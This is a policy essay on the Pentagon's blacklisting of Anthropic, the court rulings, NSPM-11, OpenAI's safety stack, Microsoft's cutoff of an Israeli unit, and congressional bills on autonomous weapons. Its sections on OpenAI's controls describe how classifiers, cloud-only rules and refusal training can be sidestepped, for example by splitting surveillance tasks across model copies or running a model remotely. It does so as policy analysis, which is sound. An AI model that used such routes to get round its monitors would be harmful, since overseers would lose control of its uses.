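The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. One of them, section 3252 of title 10, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco held that this language refers to covert acts, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond before the designation.

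Hegseth skipped steps that the law required. He had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his letters did not discuss this. Pentagon rules called for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment. Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote it instead and finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

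The Pentagon's reasons also changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might alter or shut off Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed that it had no access to a model after delivery, and the Pentagon did not dispute this. The Pentagon's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to deploy it.

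Lin's ruling set aside the designation. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. The government's earlier appeal, against her preliminary order in March, had been on hold while both sides waited for the other court to rule.

The D.C. Circuit reviewed the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war. In September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

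The 2018 law is broader than section 3252. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny its use. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. On the majority's reading, the vendor's motives do not matter. Anthropic shapes what Claude will do whenever it trains a new version, and the court reasoned that the Pentagon could not manage with models "trapped in amber".

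The majority also excused the lack of advance notice. The Pentagon had sent its supporting material on 19 March, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused in June to change his mind, so in the majority's view an earlier hearing would have made no difference. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. The two rulings are therefore compatible on the meaning of supply chain risk, although they disagree about why the Pentagon acted.

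In dissent, Judge Henderson argued that words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" show that Congress was concerned with deception. She wrote that, under the majority's ruling, any contractor "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon considers unreasonable counts as a risk. If she is right about the effect of the ruling, a vendor that can enforce its limits is in more danger than one that puts them in a contract and never acts on them. The Pentagon relied on more than the contract terms, including the questions about the Maduro operation, so a later court could limit the ruling to similar facts. But nearly every AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, and few would want to go to court to find out whether the ruling covers them.

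On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by mid-November, and the designation remained in force.

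In practice, such a designation restricts less than Hegseth first claimed, and the government later conceded that no statute allowed his ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, published by the law firm Wiley, the Justice Department told Lin's court that under section 3252 contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system.

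The commercial harm to Anthropic went beyond what the law required. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its defence-related revenue. Those losses would be many times larger than any damages it could expect to win for a breach of its usage policy.

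### Making the pressure standard

Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, turned this pressure into general policy. It tells agencies to prevent companies from disabling military AI and from materially changing it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, officials must terminate contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This includes contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor, so supplying a model through Palantir would not protect a company.

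A single claim over the drone would probably not amount to a repeated pattern, and asking for damages does not stop the military from using anything. A vendor that twice cut off service over a breach would be much more exposed. The memorandum does not specify how many incidents make a pattern, gives the company no hearing, and creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

Officials can terminate a contract for convenience or for default. Termination for default requires a failure by the contractor, and can leave it paying the extra cost of a replacement. If the contract allowed the vendor to suspend service, doing so would not be a failure. Under the standard clauses, a wrongful default termination is treated as one for convenience, so the vendor would recover payment owed for past work but still lose the contract. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year if they need the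 company, and must report them to two of the President's assistants. A vendor whose model is hard to replace therefore has some protection, but it depends on officials renewing the exception.

The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has proposed similar terms. Tillipman reported in March that its draft clause would require vendors to allow use for any lawful government purpose, and would bar AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The clause would govern how the model behaves as well as what the contract allows. If the agency adopted it in that form, a company could not avoid such terms by selling only to civilian agencies.

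It is hard to distinguish a vendor's discretionary policy from a description of what its product can safely do. Anthropic refused to allow Claude's use in autonomous weapons partly because it thought Claude was too unreliable for them. Anthropic could argue that this limit describes the product, like a manufacturer's warning not to use a ladder as a bridge. An agency could reply that the company had made a policy choice about how much risk to accept. Under the draft wording that Tillipman quotes, this distinction could decide whether a refusal breaches the contract.

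### The case against a supplier's off switch

The government's case is strongest during an operation. If a company disabled a targeting or translation system because it suspected a breach, troops relying on the system could die. The company would also have very little information, since it could not see the classified orders or intelligence that might explain what the system was doing.

There is precedent for this concern. Elon Musk has said that in 2022 he refused an urgent request to activate his Starlink satellite service near Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet, because he thought it would make SpaceX complicit in escalating the war. An executive in another country made that decision for a government fighting for its survival. Altman has accepted the general principle that vendors should not make such decisions. According to Tillipman, he told OpenAI employees, "You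 do not get to make operational decisions."

But this argument applies only to enforcement that interrupts an operation, and most forms of enforcement do not. A vendor can audit records afterwards, claim damages or decline to renew a contract without interfering with a system that troops are using. Anthropic had no off switch, and the Pentagon told Lin's court that real-time access was not its "true concern". Testing, and the government approval that NSPM-11 already requires for changes, would address much of the Pentagon's remaining worry about poisoned updates while leaving the contract's limits in place.

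The Pentagon could go further and accept an independent arbitrator with a security clearance who could suspend a disputed use once the current operation had ended. Commanders would keep their tools in combat, and the vendor in the drone example could get a decision in days instead of years. The contract language OpenAI has published does not provide for such an arbitrator.

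## Controls that the vendor keeps in its own hands

A vendor that runs its own model can refuse a request immediately, without first proving a breach to a contracting officer or a judge. The Pentagon cannot remove this safeguard by rewriting a directive. Tillipman thinks such controls may be the most meaningful protection in OpenAI's agreement, because they could prevent a use that contract remedies would address only months or years later.

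A vendor cannot act on a warning that only its customer receives, so it matters who operates a control. According to thezvi, Anthropic's Claude Gov had classifiers, programs that check requests for signs of misuse, which could refuse a request or flag it for later analysis. He also says that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. This seems to conflict with the court's finding that Anthropic could see neither prompts nor risk scores, unless the engineers saw queries only while helping to install the system.

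### OpenAI's four controls

OpenAI criticises other AI companies for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. It says it has kept "full discretion" over its "safety stack", the technical controls around the model, and can independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines.

| Control | What it could stop | What it could only record | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
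| Cloud-only deployment | Running the model inside a drone or missile | Requests that reach the data centre | A model in the data centre that directs weapons elsewhere |
| Classifiers | Requests that reveal a forbidden purpose | Doubtful requests, for later review | What people and other software do with an answer |
| Cleared staff | Little directly, though they can withhold help or alert the company | Misuse they happen to see | Work in units they have no access to |
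| Safety training | Requests the model recognises as harmful | Nothing by itself | The wider operation a request belongs to |

Under the cloud-only rule, OpenAI does not put its models on edge devices (computers at the place of use, such as a chip inside a drone). It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. This is partly right, because an enemy can cut a drone off from a distant model by jamming its radio link. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon's bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* adds that the leading models of early 2026 needed too much computing power to fit comfortably in a drone and were poor at real-time targeting. If so, the Pentagon gave up little by accepting the rule.

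A weapon can also use a model that runs elsewhere. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes drones in Ukraine on which a cheap onboard computer judges whether an object is a target, while the rest of the processing happens in the cloud. It quotes The Atlantic, which called the difference between cloud and edge "less a wall and more of a gradient". The cloud-only rule would not prevent strikes by the drone that patrols a road for two hours and destroys military vehicles if a model in a data centre chose each vehicle and sent its position over a working radio link.

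A classifier might catch that case if the requests made clear what the drone was doing. It could also block a request to compile a named American's movements, because the wording reveals the purpose. It is much less useful when the important fact is not in the request. For example, Transformer cites a report in The Verge that quotes a source as saying classifiers could not confirm whether a person had reviewed a model's decision to attack before the strike.

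Ordinary requests are even harder for a classifier to screen. Suppose one analyst asks the model to translate an intercepted phone call and another asks it to summarise the traffic around a warehouse. The model's answers might end up in Maven and help to put the warehouse on a target list. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that the military uses Maven in every combatant command. A classifier that blocked requests like these would make the model nearly useless for intelligence work. If the classifier allows them, OpenAI will have a record of two apparently harmless tasks but not of any resulting strike.

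The number of requests is a problem too. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) quotes the Pentagon's figure of "tens of millions of prompts" from its employees in five months. If the total was 30 million, a classifier that wrongly flagged one request in a thousand would have raised about 200 false alarms a day. OpenAI's classified system probably handles far fewer requests, but only people with security clearances can review them.

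OpenAI says that cleared engineers will help the government use the system and that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". It does not say how many there are, which requests they see or whether they can stop one. The 27 February contract amendment lets OpenAI send engineers to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, as The Intercept reported. An engineer at a command might notice problems that a classifier could not detect, such as officers approving a list of targets without reading it.

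But these engineers' main job is to make the system work for the military. Understanding AI points out that reporting a classified programme could damage their careers and expose them to legal liability. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that the contracts show the companies' staff are far more closely integrated into Pentagon AI development than outsiders had understood. Working this closely with the military gives a vendor more information but may make its staff less willing to object.

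The last control is training the model to refuse. OpenAI says it will not supply "guardrails off" versions. Unlike a classifier or an engineer, this training is part of the model, but the model still has only the information it gets from its users and their software. Understanding AI notes that a surveillance programme would naturally divide its work among many copies of a model, and each copy might have too little context to recognise the programme. Refusals do seem to matter to the Pentagon, since it proposed the "minimal refusal rates" clause that OpenAI says it rejected.

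### When a control blocks a lawful use

Suppose the patrol drone has passed senior review and its strikes comply with the law of war. An officer asks OpenAI's model to choose which vehicles to strike, but a classifier blocks the request because OpenAI's red lines forbid using the model to direct autonomous weapons. Tillipman asks whether the block or the contract's "all lawful purposes" term would prevail, and the published clauses do not resolve the question.

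OpenAI could argue that permission to use a product for any lawful purpose does not guarantee that the product will perform every lawful task. If the contract defines the "AI System" to include the safety stack, the Pentagon agreed to buy a system that refuses some requests. The Pentagon could reply that "all lawful purposes" would mean little if OpenAI could narrow it at any time by updating a filter. The redacted section on system oversight might settle this dispute.

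Two accounts of the deal conflict, and the published clauses support neither. The Verge's source said that OpenAI's classifiers would not be allowed to block an action the government considered legal. A personal blog post, *The Same Red Lines, Different Ink*, relays the opposite claim, that the Pentagon will not force OpenAI to override a model's refusal.

Official policy favours the Pentagon's side. The January memo calls for models free of usage constraints, and Trump's June memorandum calls for government approval of material changes to military AI. Making a classifier stricter could count as a material change, so OpenAI might need the Pentagon's consent to strengthen its own safeguard.

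OpenAI's design could also give it the kind of power that the Pentagon feared Anthropic had, although Anthropic did not have it. OpenAI says it runs and updates the controls around its model, so one of its classifiers could block an urgent request during a mission. The Pentagon has a reasonable interest in testing those controls and knowing what they will block before it relies on the system.

Google's agreement requires the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, according to 9to5Google. A filter that the customer can have changed is like a customer policy, because it protects only as long as the customer wants it to. Axios reported in April that this made Google's contract more permissive than OpenAI's.

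"Full discretion" has a weakness, since it lets OpenAI loosen a control as well as tighten it. None of the published clauses requires the company to keep its classifiers at any particular setting. If the Pentagon persuaded OpenAI to relax a classifier, neither side would have to amend the published terms, so the public could not detect the change by comparing old and new text.

### When the model leaves the vendor's servers

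Most of the other controls depend on cloud-only deployment. If OpenAI installed its model on the Pentagon's own hardware, it would need the Pentagon's cooperation to run classifiers, read logs or send updates. The model would keep its safety training at first, but the Pentagon would hold the model's parameters and might be able to retrain it. OpenAI would then rely mostly on its contract, as Anthropic did.

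Open-weight models leave the vendor with even less control. Their developer publishes the parameters, so anyone can download them and run the model without the developer's servers. OpenAI has released models of this kind, and Bloomberg reported that a Pentagon trial of drone swarms was using them. Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years before leaving the company in June 2025, discusses the case in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*.

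An OpenAI spokesperson said on 12 February 2026 that the trial would have to comply with the company's usage policy. Shoker finds it unclear what this ruled out. The reported use was to turn spoken commands into digital instructions, and whether that counts as helping to build a weapon depends on whether one considers the model alone or the whole system. Two weeks later, OpenAI presented cloud-only deployment as a barrier to autonomous weapons. That barrier covers the models in its classified contract but not those it has already given away.

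Open-weight models can replace the best commercial ones without matching them. Understanding AI judged in March that open-weight models were already good enough for many surveillance tasks. In May, the Pentagon made agreements for classified networks with companies including Nvidia, which publishes open-weight models, and Reflection, a start-up that plans to do so. Warren asked why the department had chosen Reflection when the company had not yet publicly released a model.

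### How Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit

The clearest case of a vendor enforcing its own limit against a military customer comes from Israel. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported, in a joint investigation with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, that the Israeli military's main electronic surveillance unit, Unit 8200, was storing a vast number of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Microsoft's standard terms contain a fixed prohibition on mass surveillance of civilians.

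Microsoft had already investigated the Israeli military's use of its technology that year and "found no evidence to date" of a breach. After The Guardian's report, senior executives worried that some employees in Israel might have concealed what they knew about Unit 8200, according to a Guardian account republished by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The company opened a second inquiry led by an outside law firm, Covington & Burling.

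The investigators examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages. They did not read the customer's files because the company's privacy commitments ruled this out, as Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. Microsoft's records showed that the Israeli defence ministry was using AI services and Azure storage in the Netherlands, which supported parts of the reporting. On 25 September, Smith told employees that Microsoft had disabled specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. The company's cybersecurity work for Israel continued.

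Microsoft needed no court order to stop supplying the services, and it did so 50 days after the article. But Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the article, and intelligence sources told The Guardian that it planned to use Amazon's cloud, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment. There is no sign that losing Microsoft's services ended the surveillance.

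The inquiry also had consequences inside Microsoft. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that the head of the Israeli office, Alon Haimovich, left in May 2026 and that Microsoft put the office under its French management. The Decoder (2026) reported that Microsoft tightened its rules for work in conflict zones and published a summary of the investigation that did not mention the departures. Microsoft's relationship with the Israeli defence ministry survived, and JNS, a Jewish news agency, reported that the ministry was likely to seek renewal of key contracts on a smaller scale.

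The case suggests that a vendor can act against misuse but may struggle to discover it. Smith thanked The Guardian for its reporting, which relied partly on sources with information that Microsoft could not see. A vendor on a classified American network would be even less likely to get that kind of help. Israel also could not punish Microsoft as the Pentagon punished Anthropic. Microsoft was one of the eight companies in the May 2026 agreements, which the Pentagon says allow it to put their technology to "lawful operational use".

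### Vendors rewrite their policies too

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The company then rewrote the page and removed the military ban without announcing the removal, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). The new policy still barred users from developing or using weapons. A spokesman said the company wanted to make its rules clearer and to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency.

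There was a reasonable case for deleting the ban, since a ban on everything military would cover defending a hospital's network as well as planning an air strike. Its enforcement was also uncertain, as The Intercept had reported in 2023 that OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce the ban against the Pentagon. Eighteen months after deleting it, OpenAI won its first large Pentagon contract. In February 2026 it brought ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, a platform for 3 million personnel, according to OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026).

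Google made its pledge in 2018, when employees protested against its work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that led to today's Maven system. Google let that contract lapse and promised not to build weapons or certain surveillance tools, according to the privacy group EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025). Data Center Dynamics reports that the pledge ruled out technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated "internationally acceptable norms".

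On 4 February 2025 Google replaced these bans with three broad principles. Its *Responsible AI* cited global competition as a reason and argued that democracies should lead in AI. The company now promises to follow widely accepted principles of international law and to assess whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks". Google makes that assessment itself, so the new standard is about as open to reinterpretation as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment".

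Google's pledge lasted more than six years, longer than the typical presidential policy on strikes or landmines. OpenAI's ban lasted at least two years, since Shoker found a complete prohibition on military use when she joined in 2021. Two policies that have both ended are weak evidence of how long vendors' limits last in general. The procedure is more worrying, because a company can change its usage policy in a day, with no comment period or notice to Congress. In OpenAI's case, the public found out from a journalist.

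Some limits also rest on reasons that may not last. Amodei objects to fully autonomous weapons because current models are too unreliable, an objection that weakens as the models improve. Shoker notes that outsiders cannot easily tell what standard of reliability would satisfy him. According to Transformer, Anthropic made a pitch in the Pentagon's $100 million contest for voice-controlled drone swarms, though a pitch for part of such a system need not contradict the company's stated limit.

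Vendors can also tighten their rules. Tillipman writes that OpenAI added its surveillance language in March 2026, after hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic and a user boycott had helped Claude reach the top of Apple's App Store. Google withdrew from the drone swarm contest after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware.

Staff pressure has not been dependable. In 2018 Google's employees helped to end a Pentagon contract, but Google later signed a classified deal despite opposition from Alex Turner, the DeepMind researcher who called its terms merely aspirational. Turner wrote in 2026 that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal (Fortune, 2026).

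### Competition from less restrictive vendors

Altman's remarks to employees show how competition limits OpenAI's own controls. He hoped the company's models would be good enough for the government to keep working with it "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." A vendor with a clearly better model can insist on more controls, but its lead may last only until a competitor's next release.

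The Pentagon now has many suppliers to choose from. Its May agreements also covered SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Officials said they wanted to avoid depending on one vendor, which is sensible. Warren cites a New York Times report that officials also hoped the deals would push Anthropic to drop its reservations about "any lawful use". An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that using several providers makes each one less able to enforce its own policy.

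Suppose four vendors could perform a given task, and each had an 80 per cent chance of blocking it. If they decided independently, all four would block it only 41 per cent of the time. That figure would be higher if vendors copied one another's limits, and lower if they competed by loosening them.

A single vendor's control can still delay a programme. The Pentagon needed months to move its classified work off Claude, and during a switch like that, a refusal by the leading model could hold up a programme long enough for Congress or a journalist to notice it. The delay gets shorter once several models run on the same network.

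OpenAI seems to have recognised the problem, because it asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company. In July, Warren asked Hegseth whether all eight companies had agreed to the same terms. Google's and OpenAI's terms differed, at least in April, so if OpenAI's filters blocked a lawful task, the Pentagon could take the task to Google and ask for an adjustment.

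## Rules the customer cannot change alone: statutes and treaties

If one vendor's filters block a task, the Pentagon can take it to another vendor, but a statute would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used. Only Congress could repeal the statute, and a treaty would add a promise to other governments. But a law can let the Pentagon define a limit in a document it writes itself. Congress passed such a law on interrogating prisoners in 2005 and took ten years to close most of the gaps.

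### A law built on the Army's own manual

In 2004, photographs of American guards abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq became public. Senator John McCain, whose captors had tortured him during the Vietnam War, then pushed for the Detainee Treatment Act, which President George W. Bush signed on 30 December 2005. The act barred every US agency from cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. For prisoners in the Pentagon's custody, it also allowed only the interrogation techniques that the Army's field manual authorised.

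The manual therefore became a closed list of the techniques interrogators could use. OpenAI's weapons clause has the opposite default, allowing the Pentagon to use the system unless some rule requires human control. If the Army had deleted every technique, interrogators would have had none left to use, but OpenAI's clause would restrict very little if the Pentagon deleted the autonomy directive.

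But the act did not specify an edition of the manual, and Army officers were rewriting it while Congress debated. In December 2005, newspapers reported that the Army had prepared a classified addendum of about ten pages on interrogation methods. Such an addendum could have allowed the Pentagon to comply with McCain's closed list while using methods the public could not read about.

The Army published its new manual in September 2006 without a secret annex. The manual expressly banned waterboarding, hooding and the use of dogs. An appendix let interrogators, with a senior commander's approval, separate some prisoners from others for 30 days or longer, with as little as four hours of sleep a night. Congress did not vote on any of these changes.

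The manual did not bind the CIA, which only had to obey the general ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. In July 2007, Justice Department lawyers concluded that the agency could keep a prisoner awake for up to 96 hours and slap him without breaking that ban. A closed list would have left much less room for this reading. Congress voted in 2008 to extend the manual to the CIA, but Bush vetoed the bill. Obama extended the manual to the agency by executive order in January 2009, but a later president could have revoked the order.

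### What the 2016 law fixed

McCain and Senator Dianne Feinstein wrote a stronger rule into the defence act for fiscal 2016, which Obama signed in November 2015.

| Gap before the act | What Congress added | What officials can still decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 2005 list covered only the Pentagon's prisoners | The list now covers prisoners that any US agency holds in an armed conflict | Federal law enforcement agencies may use their own lawful methods |
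| The Army could replace the manual with a very different one | The act names Field Manual 2-22.3, as it stood at enactment, or a "similar successor" | Whether a new manual is similar |
| A revised manual could permit harsher methods | Regular reviews must ensure that its methods do not involve force or the threat of force | What counts as a threat |
| The Army could add secret techniques | The manual must stay public, and revisions must appear 30 days before they take effect | How interrogators apply the text |

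The act lets the Army improve its manual, which a fixed reference to the 2006 edition would have prevented. The minimum standard and the advance notice make this flexibility fairly safe. A contract could do the same by naming a policy, stating a minimum standard in its own words and requiring notice before a revision applies.

Trump campaigned in 2016 on bringing back waterboarding. In January 2017, newspapers published a draft order that would have revoked Obama's order and started a review of interrogation policy, but Trump never signed it. The statute probably helped, because an executive order could no longer authorise methods outside the manual. But his defence secretary, James Mattis, also opposed torture, and Trump said he would defer to him, so it is hard to know how much difference the statute made on its own.

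### Notice of changes to the autonomy directive

Congress has asked for much less on autonomous weapons. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days after modifying the autonomy directive, with a description of the change and the reasons for it. The committees might therefore learn of a change only after it has taken effect, and the act does not require the Secretary to tell the public.

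The notice duty also applies only when the text changes. Congress later added a duty to report waivers, but neither duty covers a new interpretation of "appropriate levels of human judgment".

Congress can delay a policy change by restricting the money for it. The Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would bar the Pentagon from spending money to cut US forces in South Korea below 28,500. The ban would lift 60 days after the Secretary certified that the cut served the national interest and sent Congress an assessment of its effects. A similar rule for the autonomy directive would give Congress time to object before a new version took effect.

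### What the Senate bill would put into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its bill, S. 4784, on 10 June 2026. Most of the language on autonomous weapons in S. 4784 came from a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted that language into the base text, as Liang reported. Section 1647 would add a permanent section to title 10 of the US Code.

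That section begins by making it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" and AI as far as practicable, with appropriate human oversight. It then lists five duties that closely follow the Pentagon's five AI ethics principles. A notable difference is that the Senate text calls for deliberate steps to ensure accuracy, rather than to minimise unintended bias as the Pentagon's "equitable" principle does.

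Under the bill, the Secretary would have to ensure that people exercise appropriate levels of human judgment and "consistently monitor" any autonomous weapon that uses AI. As far as practicable, weapons would also need to:

- let operators supervise them and stop an attack
- have a fail-safe that allows manual control if an enemy jams or deceives them
- give operators enough information to understand what they are doing
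- keep records of target data, the system's reasoning and the operators' actions.

The record-keeping duty could matter most after a strike goes wrong. The bill covers AI that helps to validate a target or decide whether to attack it, so the duty would probably apply to Maven. Investigators of a strike like the one on the school at Minab could then use the records to see what the software recommended and what the reviewing officer did. The bill would also create a central repository for failures and near misses, including cases where a system chose the wrong target but nobody attacked it.

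The Senate text would write a form of senior review into law, but with fewer than the three officials the directive requires at each stage. The under secretary for research and engineering, or someone else the Secretary designates, would verify the weapon after consulting the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. That under secretary is Emil Michael, who negotiated against Anthropic's limits. The under secretary for policy, who now has a say at both stages, would have no say under the Senate text.

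The bill is stricter in other ways. A verification would expire after three years, and the Pentagon would have to review weapons that earlier versions of the directive exempted, unless the bill itself exempts them. The Pentagon's director of operational testing would have to ensure that weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for the director's office by two-thirds.

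The clearest prohibition concerns nuclear weapons. The Secretary could not use AI for "the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" unless another statute allowed it. This prohibition doesn't depend on a judgment about what human control is appropriate, and a new directive could not remove it. It covers only the decision to launch or detonate. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill would also have banned using AI to choose nuclear targets, but the committee did not adopt that ban.

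### Four ways around the Senate text

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly's amendment would prevent the removal of people from the kill chain, effectively overriding Trump's June order to update the Pentagon's directive. This is partly right, since the Pentagon could still delete the human judgment standard from its directive, but a statute would continue to require it.

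The Pentagon would still decide what the standard means. The bill divides "appropriate levels of human judgment" into two levels according to how much danger a failure would cause. Level 1 covers weapons that pose little or no risk to people, and Level 2 covers those that pose moderate or high risk. The definition does not say what a person has to do at either level. The bill also defines "ultimate human responsibility" as the ability to supervise, intervene in or stop an attack, but only "when appropriate given system design".

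The bill's duty to monitor weapons consistently might rule out the patrol drone that strikes vehicles with nobody watching, which would make the bill stricter than the directive. But if engineers had designed the drone to work without a radio link, the Pentagon could argue that supervision was not appropriate for that design, and that checking the drone before and after each patrol counted as consistent monitoring. A later Secretary could adopt either reading without asking Congress.

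The exceptions give the Pentagon a second route. Weapons that the directive exempts from senior review must still follow the directive's testing rules. The Senate text, however, exempts its listed classes of weapons from nearly all its requirements, including testing. The Senate exception for supervised weapons that intercept urgent or massed attacks is not limited to defending staffed bases and crewed vehicles. Testing rules for the automated gun with the stop button would still come only from the directive.

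The statute also exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", the same exception that excludes most targeting software from the directive. Yet under a later clause, the statute applies to AI used in lethal targeting. A court would probably try to give that clause some effect, so the statute should cover Maven. Congress could remove the doubt by deleting the exception.

The Senate bill's definition of an autonomous weapon leaves out a weapon that only uses terminal guidance, the steering in the last part of its flight, to find a "target class" that an operator has chosen. The 2023 directive does not accept a general class as a target group, so the bill's definition could exclude some weapons that the Pentagon now treats as autonomous.

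The third route is an emergency clause. The drafters probably left a waiver out of section 1647 on purpose, because the same bill's section on software suppliers lets the Secretary waive its rule case by case. But under the emergency clause, nothing in section 1647 may prevent the "rapid development and deployment" of military AI in a national security crisis, conflict or war. Unlike a waiver under the directive, the clause requires no official's signature and no notice to Congress. The Pentagon could have relied on it throughout the war in Iran.

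The same clause describes the section as "temporary in nature" until the technology matures enough to need less direct oversight. It sets no end date and does not let the Secretary declare that the law has ended. A court might treat the clause as a statement of hope, but officials could cite it to justify looser readings of "appropriate" as AI improves.

The fourth weakness is enforcement, because the section gives nobody a right to sue. Federal law generally lets people challenge unlawful government action, but it excludes military authority exercised in the field in wartime, and a vendor might struggle to show that a breach had harmed it. Congress could hold hearings or cut funding, and it would receive an annual report under the section until 2037.

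Several provisions also refer to department policy. Weapons must operate in line with "Department of Defense policy", and legal reviews must follow three named directives or their successors. These are dynamic references, but less dangerous than the one in OpenAI's contract, because they add duties to a standard already in the statute. A new directive could weaken those duties without removing the standard.

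### The surveillance clause

The Senate bill is much weaker than Anthropic's own limits, though Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes it as essentially a ban on the uses Anthropic opposed. Anthropic's limit covers fully autonomous weapons, while the bill bans lethal autonomous weapons only where they lack appropriate human judgment. The bill's limit on surveillance is even weaker.

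The bill bars the Pentagon from using AI to track or profile people in the United States in ways the Constitution does not permit, wherever the data came from, but it exempts anything done "in accordance with applicable provisions of law". The ban would therefore not stop the data purchases that Amodei objected to unless a court found them unconstitutional.

The clause may not apply to most surveillance. Near its end, the section limits its requirements to lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting, and a program that searches Americans' location records is neither. Lawyers could argue that the ban still applies because a prohibition is different from a requirement, or because Congress cannot have meant to write a ban with no effect. Moving the surveillance rule into its own section would be safer.

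### The House version and the rival bills

The House Armed Services Committee's bill, H.R. 8800, would instead order the Pentagon to write or revise its own rules for AI that may "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The systems covered include software that plans operations, develops targets or suggests which weapon to use. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change".

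The House language is clearer than the Senate's on whether targeting software belongs under the autonomy directive, but it leaves more of the content to the Pentagon, and Liang describes it as less specific and more deferential. Officials could comply by writing a weak policy on targeting software and could weaken it further later, because Congress would have settled only that a policy must exist and what it must cover. A final law could combine the House's coverage of targeting software with the Senate's duties on records, testing and intervention.

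Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), supplied much of the Senate committee's language but had a stronger final check. It would bar the Pentagon from fielding a weapon that can attack without supervision until the director of operational testing certifies it. Testers acting as the enemy would first have to try to jam or deceive it. The director would also have to publish testing standards within 18 months.

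| | 2023 directive | Senate committee's section 1647 | Kelly's bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can change it | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary | Congress | Congress |
| Who must approve fielding | Three senior officials | One under secretary or the Secretary's designee | The director of operational testing |
| Is targeting software covered? | Probably not | Probably, despite a confusing exception | Yes for design rules, no for certification |
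| When the Pentagon must check again | After a substantial change | Every three years | After a significant software update |
| Way out in an emergency | A waiver by the Deputy Secretary | A general clause for crises and wars | None in the text |

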